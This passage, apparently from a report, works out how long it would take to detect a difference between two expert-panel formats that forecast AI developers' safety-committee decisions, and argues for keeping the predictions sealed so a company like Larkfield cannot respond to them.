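Detecting even a useful difference between the formats could take years. Suppose the structured panel's average score is better by 0.05, and the gap between the panels varies across predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2. The organizers would need about 125 independent predictions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers with ten predictions each provide 60 per round, but events at the same company tend to be correlated. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, those 60 are equivalent to only about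 16 independent predictions, so the test would take eight rounds, or four years at two rounds a year. Having both panels judge all twelve developers would halve that time.

The predictions should stay sealed until the six months are up. If Larkfield learned that the experts expected its committee to skip the next review, it might hold the review to prove them wrong. That would be good for safety, but it would make an accurate prediction look like a mistake.
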